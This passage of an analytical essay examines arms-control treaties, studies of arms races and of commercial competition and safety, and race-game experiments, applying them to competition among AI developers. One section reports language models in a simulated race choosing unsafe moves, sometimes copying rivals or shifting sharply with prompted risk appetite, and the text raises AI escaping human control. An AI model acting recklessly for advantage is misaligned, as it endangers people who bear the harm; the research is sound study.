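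The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had far more intrusive checks than earlier arms agreements. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and visited former bases at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The total ban made verification easier, because a single banned missile would prove a violation. Cheating would also have gained either country little, since both kept long-range missiles and could still put medium-range ones on ships and aircraft.

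That exception later helped Russia to cheat, according to American officials. In 2018 Daniel Coats, then the director of national intelligence, explained that the treaty allowed tests of ship- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. He said Russia had developed a banned weapon by testing a missile this way at long range, and then firing the same missile from a mobile launcher at a permitted shorter range. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and accused the United States of building launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

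The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, before most of this happened. Inspections might have made the programme harder to hide, but the American government detected it anyway and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Five years of complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles and had many of them. Detection was therefore only part of the problem, because the United States had no penalty that would make Russia comply and the treaty did not bind China, which now mattered most to Washington.

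### New START and its expiry

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023 and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine.

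Though hostile to each other, the United States and Russia stayed close to the agreed limits for almost six years without inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials using remote monitoring found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Staying close to the limits may have been easier because a decade of earlier inspections had taught each side a great deal about the other's forces.

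In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. American officials wanted a new treaty that also covered China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START had left out. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) supports the decision not to extend the limits and accuses Russia of having flouted the treaty for years. The accusation is fair for inspections and data, but the American compliance findings support only a much milder accusation about warhead numbers.

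Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Either country could exceed them quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines, and could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads on land and 200 to 300 at sea, and could also load more weapons onto its bombers. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the US Navy had begun to put more missiles on some submarines. That would be surprisingly fast, because the money Congress had set aside to reopen the submarines' closed launch tubes was for work after 1 March.

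Talks on a replacement have barely begun. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no dialogue was under way. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

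The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that their statement contained no steps towards limits. It also describes a possible opening for negotiations. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts, but Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition before the meeting. The world's stock of warheads is still shrinking slightly. It stood at about 12,187 in June, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects it to start growing in the next few years, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

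### The Asilomar conference

Biologists restricted their own research in the 1970s without a treaty. They had just learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

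The pause held partly because it was short and did not affect most biology research. Few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who broke the pause could gain only by publishing first, which would show colleagues exactly what the scientist had done. From 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Scientists also knew that legislators might impose stricter rules. The institutes began to relax their rules in the late 1970s, as the research continued without any sign of the feared harm.

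Commercial competition put the rules under strain. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how several teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard group that used natural human genes had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. The winners, the new company Genentech and its partners, built the gene chemically, which the rules treated much more leniently. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that agreement had been easier in 1975 because most of the scientists worked for public institutions, whereas many now had commercial interests to protect. Asilomar also did not restrain secret military work such as the Soviet biological weapons programme.

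### Conditions for successful restraint

| Agreement | Who had to agree | What secret cheating would have gained | How long the limits held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Two very unequal powers | Possibly the world's only atomic bombs | They never began |
| Naval treaties | Five navies | Some extra tonnage | 1922 to 1936 |
| Montreal Protocol | The main producers, then everyone | Cheaper foam and refrigerants | Since 1989 |
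| INF Treaty | Two powers | Missiles that largely duplicated others | 1988 to 2019, with a late Russian breach |
| New START | Two powers | A few more warheads | 2011 to 2026 |
| Asilomar rules | Leading biologists and their funders | Earlier publication | A few years, until the fear faded |

Limits held when a country that secretly broke them would have gained little before the others could respond. This mattered more than whether there were inspectors. The naval powers kept to their limits without inspectors because shipyards are easy to watch. The ban on biological weapons also had no inspectors, but the Soviet Union could break it secretly because its weapons plants could pass for civilian ones.

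Most of the parties also had another way to get what they wanted. Chemical companies could sell new refrigerants, biologists could use weakened bacteria, and both nuclear powers could retaliate without medium-range missiles. Each clear limit encouraged competitors to look for things it did not cover, such as cruisers and synthetic genes.

The Montreal Protocol has lasted longest, and its members have repeatedly added new chemicals and stricter deadlines. The naval treaties adapted less well when Japan rejected its place in the ratio, as did the nuclear treaties when China built up its forces. But six famous cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary, especially since the outcomes were known before anyone looked for the conditions.

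### A biased sample

Governments mostly sign agreements they expect to keep, so a list of successful treaties may be weak evidence of how well treaties would work on harder problems. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), suggesting that states usually comply because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The Montreal Protocol fits this description for the United States, at least at first. The treaties on battleships and medium-range missiles fit it less well, because governments destroyed expensive weapons they had recently built or were still building.

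Many agreements also failed and are now forgotten. In 1139 a church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians, with little effect. In 1899 most of the great powers renounced projectiles designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, arguing that cylinders were not projectiles, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that agreements are scarce because monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating often reveals too much about the monitored side's defences. The Baruch Plan faced the same dilemma.

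The historical record also understates some restraint, because restraint without a treaty leaves little trace. The United States and the Soviet Union both explored weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, then dropped them without an agreement. A few clear counterexamples are still enough to refute the claim that races cannot be stopped. But because of these biases, we cannot estimate the next agreement's chances from the share of famous agreements that succeeded.

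### Why AI may be harder

Zaidi and Dafoe note that, compared with early nuclear technology, private companies do most of the work on AI, more people can enter the field, and outsiders would find it harder to check what is going on. Governments have dealt with this checking problem before by limiting something easier to check than what they feared. Naval negotiators limited tonnage because they could not measure fighting power, and New START limited missile launchers as well as warheads because launchers are much easier to see from space.

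Large data centres or specialised chips might serve the same purpose for AI. But better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on either, just as naval designers fitted more power into 10,000 tons. The parties would have to keep tightening the limit, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did.

The gain from cheating may be a more serious difference. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Russia could exceed its warhead limit slightly without changing the balance of power. A developer that secretly trained a much better model might use it to speed up research and extend its lead. In that case an AI agreement would have the Baruch Plan's main weakness, and taking five years to notice a breach, as monitors did with CFC-11, would be far too slow.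 If a secret lead brought only a temporary market advantage, the naval and missile treaties would be closer precedents.

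## Measured effects of arms races and commercial competition

Because famous cases are a biased sample, political scientists and economists also try to collect every case of a certain kind, such as all serious disputes between major powers or all car emissions tests in New York State, and compare those with more competition to those with less. Arms races come before wars more often than chance would explain, though the races may not cause the wars. Commercial competition has made some services worse and others safer.

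### Disputes that became wars

Richardson's equations describe how an arms race grows but not whether it ends in war. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to find out. He fitted a curve to each power's military spending to estimate how quickly it was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two rates and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

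Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, found two serious faults in Wallace's analysis. Wallace's index multiplied the two states' rates of arming, so it could be high when one was arming very fast and the other hardly at all, and some of his arms races may have been one-sided. He had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate dispute that led to war, including the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945, when the war was almost over. Diehl combined such cases and counted an arms race only if both states had raised their military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. The difference in how often disputes with and without arms races led to war then shrank so much that chance alone would produce one as large about three times in ten.

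In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by applying several measures of arms races to several lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table shows her result for one list of 257 disputes, using Diehl's measure.

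| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Of the 53 disputes in Sample's data that followed an arms race, 14 became wars. If arms races had made no difference, about 6 would have, and chance would produce so large a gap only about three times in ten thousand. Disputes that followed an arms race were roughly three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, but nearly three-quarters of them still ended without war.

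All three studies begin with a list of disputes, so they cannot test the claim by supporters of deterrence that a strong army stops disputes from starting. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore looked for arms races among "strategic rivals" from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found no sign of deterrence. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars.

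*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the count to minor powers. It found that mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. Among major powers, the effect disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons may be the reason. If so, the older figures exaggerate the risk that an AI race would lead to war between the United States and China.

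### Why the cause is hard to isolate

States that hate and fear each other are more likely both to start arms races and to go to war, so hostility alone could produce figures like Sample's. Suppose bitter rivals have 100 disputes, 50 of them after an arms race, and 20 per cent become wars whether or not there was a race. Other states have 400 disputes, 20 of them after an arms race, and 5 per cent become wars either way. Then 11 of the 70 disputes after arms races become wars (16 per cent), compared with 29 of the other 430 (7 per cent). Arms races appear to more than double the risk of war, although in this example they have no effect on it.

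In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl responded to Sample by asking for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues partly addressed the risk of a spurious link by comparing rivals with other rivals, and by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation to war. But the link could still be spurious, since some rivals are more hostile than others and a government may arm because it already expects a war.

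In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl examined arms races at different stages of a rivalry. They found that races are much more common inside rivalries than outside them, and are linked to war mainly in rivalries that have already lasted some time. An arms race may therefore make a long-standing rivalry more dangerous but be unable to turn peaceful neighbours into enemies. Nioutsikos, who is trying to identify races by combining statistics with historical research, writes that the debate seems to have reached a stalemate.

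Economists have recently found evidence in favour of arming. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years and compared each country with itself at different times. Higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the next few years. A 12 per cent rise in spending, about a typical yearly change, was associated with a 2 per cent relative fall in the risk of conflict ten years later, for example from 26 per cent to about 25.5 per cent. The risk fell by 3.6 per cent for democracies but rose by 0.84 per cent for autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro think the true effect may be more favourable, since countries that expect a war tend to arm beforehand.

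Their results contradict Sample's less directly than they seem to. They measured each country's spending whether or not a rival matched it, and most of the conflicts in their data are civil wars. For individual countries, they found no clear effect on wars between states. For pairs of countries, an 11 per cent rise in joint spending went with a 5.3 per cent lower risk of conflict ten years later, but only if they included cases where one country backed the other's enemies. That result is based on 61 conflicts. A strong army could deter rebels even if a race between two hostile governments makes war more likely.

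All these researchers counted wars, not accidents with weapons. If an AI race is dangerous mainly because developers release systems they cannot control, their figures are of little use for estimating the size of the danger, and studies of competition and quality are more relevant.

### Scientists racing to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether scientists do worse work when they fear that somebody else will publish first. They used scores from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that rates the quality of the protein structures biologists deposit there. The scores measure, for example, how much detail the experiment captured and how well the proposed structure fits the data.

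"Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science" examined 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the Protein Data Bank. It ranked them by how often other researchers could be expected to cite the result, using only what scientists knew beforehand, such as how many papers already discussed the protein. Proteins near the top of the ranking were about 60 per cent more likely than those near the bottom to be the subject of a race between two teams. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. In a normal distribution, a fall of that size would take an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

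To check whether promising proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for size and complexity, which reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists prefer fashionable proteins, and projects on promising proteins were still clearly worse. Finally, they looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many kinds of protein as possible and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as a protein's promise rose, as one would expect if racing was the cause.

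In a companion article, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21 per cent fewer citations. This penalty is much smaller than the one in Tan's model of an AI race, where losers get almost nothing, yet it was still accompanied by a measurable loss of care.

Other teams later produced better structures of the same proteins, which eventually restored most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A hurried AI developer could also correct many of its mistakes in the next version, but it could not undo a catastrophe that a mistake had already caused.

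### Garages that test car emissions

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them at a fixed price. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's future repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby were more lenient.

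Each additional rival within about two city blocks of a garage raised the share of cars that the garage passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that it should have failed. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones.

Garages in busy areas might have passed more cars because the cars were cleaner or the mechanics were better, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Mechanics can cheat by clearing a car's stored fault codes before the test, and the rules made this easier with cars built before 2001. Rivals raised the pass rate for those older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. Rivals also had no such effect at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose.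 These comparisons are strong evidence that competition for customers caused the leniency.

Competition between neighbouring garages was still only a small part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from older kinds of test that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Each extra rival adds little to that share. The main fault was a system that let drivers choose and reward their own inspector, which applied even to garages with no rival nearby.

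Other industries show similar pressures. Bennett and colleagues describe research finding that the entry of a third credit-rating agency led to more generous ratings. The companies being rated paid for those ratings. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were probably in a laboratory test and run differently there.

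### Hospitals that compete for patients

Competition can also save lives. From 2006 the English health service let patients who needed planned treatment choose between several hospitals. The government paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they could not compete on price. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, compared hospitals with many potential competitors and hospitals with few, before and after the reform.

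Death rates fell more where patients had more choice. Gaynor and his co-authors measured concentration by squaring each hospital's share of local patients and adding the squares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four hospitals with equal shares. When this index was 10 per cent lower, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack fell by about 3 per cent. They found a smaller fall in deaths from all causes and no increase in spending.

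Heart-attack patients usually go to hospital by ambulance and do not choose where. Gaynor and his co-authors treated their survival as a sign of how well a hospital was run overall. Critics led by the public health professor Allyson Pollock had rejected similar reasoning in another study of the reform, arguing in *The Lancet* in 2011 that the study gave no evidence that choice saved lives. Hospitals with many competitors are also mostly in cities, where new heart treatments may have arrived sooner. The comparison with earlier years removes permanent differences between city and country hospitals, but not differences that appeared at the same time as the reform.

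An earlier experiment in the same health service had a different result. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors and could negotiate prices. Buyers knew how long patients waited but had little information about how many died. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that hospitals with more competition had shorter waiting times and higher death rates after heart attacks. They concluded that hospitals had neglected unmeasured aspects of quality to improve what buyers could see.

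Garages and hospitals both had fixed prices after 2006, so fixed prices cannot explain the difference between them. Unable to compete on price, they competed on what their customers wanted, which was survival for patients and a certificate for drivers.

### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the American government decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. When Congress ended these controls, new airlines appeared, fares fell and several old companies went bankrupt. The accident rate, which had been falling for decades, kept falling, although many people had feared that airlines would save money on maintenance and training. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous.

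Better aircraft and air traffic control were improving safety at the same time, so accidents might have fallen even faster without deregulation. Small commuter airlines, which took over many minor routes from larger ones, also had worse safety records. On the other hand, cheap fares persuaded some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous per mile.

In an earlier study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's profit margin with its safety record the following year. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the effect was strongest among the smaller airlines. Intense competition could therefore reduce safety by leaving companies too poor to pay for it. This is consistent with the falling accident rate, because other changes that made flying safer could have outweighed the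 financial pressure on weak airlines.

The government had deregulated fares and routes but not safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set standards for aircraft, pilots and maintenance, and it could ground an airline. Pilots also had a reason to care about safety because they were on board. Passengers probably did less to keep airlines safe. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman estimated in 1988 that a fatal crash cost an airline only about 1 per cent of its stock-market value.

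### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same regulator failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. The report traces the disaster to competition with Airbus, Boeing's only serious rival in large passenger jets.

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that used much less fuel. The following summer, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but that would have taken years, so it decided to fit larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, so one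 faulty reading could set it off.

Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the new model without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make MCAS look unimportant, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. According to the committee, at least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but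 did not report it to the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the employees acting for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

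The committee's Democratic majority wrote its account, and others spread the blame more widely. Indonesian investigators also listed poor maintenance and mistakes by the Lion Air crew. An expert panel appointed by the transport secretary defended delegated certification as sound. Airbus faced the same competition and its new plane had no comparable fault, so the competition did not make the crashes inevitable. But internal documents directly link pressure over cost and training to decisions about MCAS, a connection that a statistical study could not show.

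Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion. A company's interest in its own survival protects the public only if the people making the decisions learn about the danger and take it seriously. The warning did not reach the regulator, and the employees who should have passed it on worked for Boeing, which was trying to catch up with a competitor.

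### When competition lowers safety

These cases suggest that competition is most likely to reduce safety when buyers cannot judge how safe a product is, when the harm falls on other people, or when inspectors depend on the companies they inspect.

| | What could buyers judge? | Who suffered from poor quality? | Who checked? | Safety or quality under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Whether the car passed | Everyone who breathed the air | Garages that needed the drivers' business | Worse |
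| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times, but hardly death rates | Patients | Public bodies | Probably worse |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Quality, at least in part | Patients | Public bodies | Probably better |
| American airlines after 1978 | Little, except after a crash | Passengers and crew | Mainly a public regulator | No visible harm |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Fuel use and training costs, but not the fault | Passengers and crew | In part, Boeing's own employees | Worse |

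No single condition determines how competition affects safety. The regulator could judge airline maintenance even though passengers could not. A reward for finishing first is a further danger because it can weaken safety even when quality is visible. In the protein studies, teams hurried even though other scientists could see the quality scores.

Customers of AI companies can judge speed, price and many everyday mistakes, so competition should make products faster, cheaper and less prone to those mistakes. Customers can't easily tell whether a model would deceive its users in rare situations or help someone make a weapon. Most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people who had not bought the product. The first two conditions therefore hold for the most serious AI risks but not for ordinary faults.

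The remaining condition is partly met. Developers do much of the safety testing of their own models, and outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release. This is closer to the certification of the 737 MAX than to airline inspection, where the regulator can inspect without permission and ground the fleet.

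## Experiments with race games, and surveys of opinion

Records from real industries seldom show what a company would have done without its rivals, and nobody can rerun the AI race under different rules. Researchers have instead put people, and more recently AI models, into small artificial races with controlled payoffs. Others have asked experts and the public what they think of the real race.

### Racing for a £2 prize

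Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got half each.

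Players also earned points in each round. If both played safe, they got 1 each, and if both played unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. An unsafe move therefore always earned more points in that round, but it could lead the winner to lose all the points from the race. The chance of this loss was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Each pair played under only one of these maximums. Tied players faced the same risk, but a loser faced none.

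The table shows the expected points from different plans over nine rounds, the average length of a race under these rules.

| One player's plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
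| Always unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who made none, so a strictly safe player was easy to exploit even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their attitudes to risk made no clear difference.

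After seeing these results, they added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. A simple comparison suggests that the difference was not just chance. But they recruited this group later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk. Once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

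### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then did an exploratory analysis, looking for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They had not committed to particular tests in advance, which makes it more likely that some of the patterns are due to chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In one of the main models, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. That would raise a 45 per cent chance to 66 per cent.

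The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the model left out the player's first move. When a player had just played unsafe and the rival had not, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The effects of copying and of falling behind both narrowly missed significance in the type of model Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others.

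The rules of the game may also explain why players who were behind were reckless. Losers faced no risk, so players who expected to lose could make unsafe moves without danger to themselves. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always plays unsafe, matching the rival for nine rounds is worth 6.8 points, but playing unsafe eight times and deliberately losing is worth 16.6. A company that lost an AI race would have no such protection if the winner's system caused a worldwide disaster.

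Some evidence comes from contests with real stakes. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who announce in advance how much they will try to lift. Lifters took more risk when they were a few places behind the leader, but those far behind took less. If AI developers behave the same way, the greatest danger would come from companies that still think they can catch up.

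Players in the race game risked only their own losses, so the experiment cannot test whether people hold back to avoid a disaster that would hurt everyone. It also cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, and unsafe moves also earned more in each round. A comparison group that played for the same round payments without a rival would help to separate the effect of competition from that of the higher payments.

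### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and averaged 56 per cent for the human players.

A rival's previous move was the best predictor of the next move of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's. People also varied much more among themselves than most of the models did. GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average but had a different pattern of play.

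Some formal race models predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players for either model. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results are a poor test of the prediction.

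Instructions mattered far more. When Pham and colleagues told models to act as executives with a high rather than a low appetite for risk, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter could therefore get almost any result by choosing the model and the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 37 per cent of those about the current state of the race and 17 per cent about expected payoffs. These results are a reason not to substitute language models for people in studies of the AI race. They may matter more directly if companies let AI agents make decisions about speed and safety.

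### Avoiding a disaster at a known point

A shared danger can make people cooperate if they know exactly where it begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

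In some groups, the students knew that the target was 150. In others, they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had paid. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the exact size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
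|---|---|---|
| Target and size of loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Target only | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Size of loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when students were uncertain about the point at which the disaster would begin. They were also less likely to keep their pledges. When the target was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but at least three-quarters bought fewer when it was unknown.

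The incentives explain the difference. Suppose the target is 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 15 each. The last student's 15 chips cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15, so they are worth buying. Everyone in this assurance game can see that, which makes the pledges believable.

If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the first 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The group can buy only 100 cheap chips, so each of these extra chips costs €1. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole but only 20 cents to the buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents as a payment. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each student gains by leaving the expensive ones to others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

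### Why an unknown danger point matters for AI

Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would escape human control or give a small group the means to kill millions. Real developers are therefore closer to the students who did not know the target than to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can pace themselves because they can see the safety threshold. One more advance may add only slightly to the chance of disaster, while the developer gets all the profit from it. Even if every developer agreed that a terrible disaster was possible, each could still think that its own next step was worth the risk.

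How far the experiment applies to AI depends on how much developers think they would personally lose, because Barrett and Dannenberg chose a loss small enough that self-interest would discourage cooperation. If the loss were more than €95 instead of €15, each expensive chip would be worth more than €1 to its buyer, and buying all 200 chips would be stable even with an unknown target. A developer that expected an AI catastrophe to destroy everything it valued might likewise have a selfish reason to make even a small reduction in the risk.

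Better knowledge of the target helps only if it is very precise. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, reports a later experiment with narrower ranges. Four groups in ten avoided disaster when they knew the target lay between 145 and 155, but none did when they knew only that it lay between 140 and 160.

That experiment gave each group only one chance to pay. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning could help a group recover from a bad start. They gave groups of six people in Australia ten rounds to contribute money. Some groups knew they needed $120. The others at first knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a narrower range halfway through.

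| What the group knew about the target | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| $84 to $156 after the warning | 4 of 10 |
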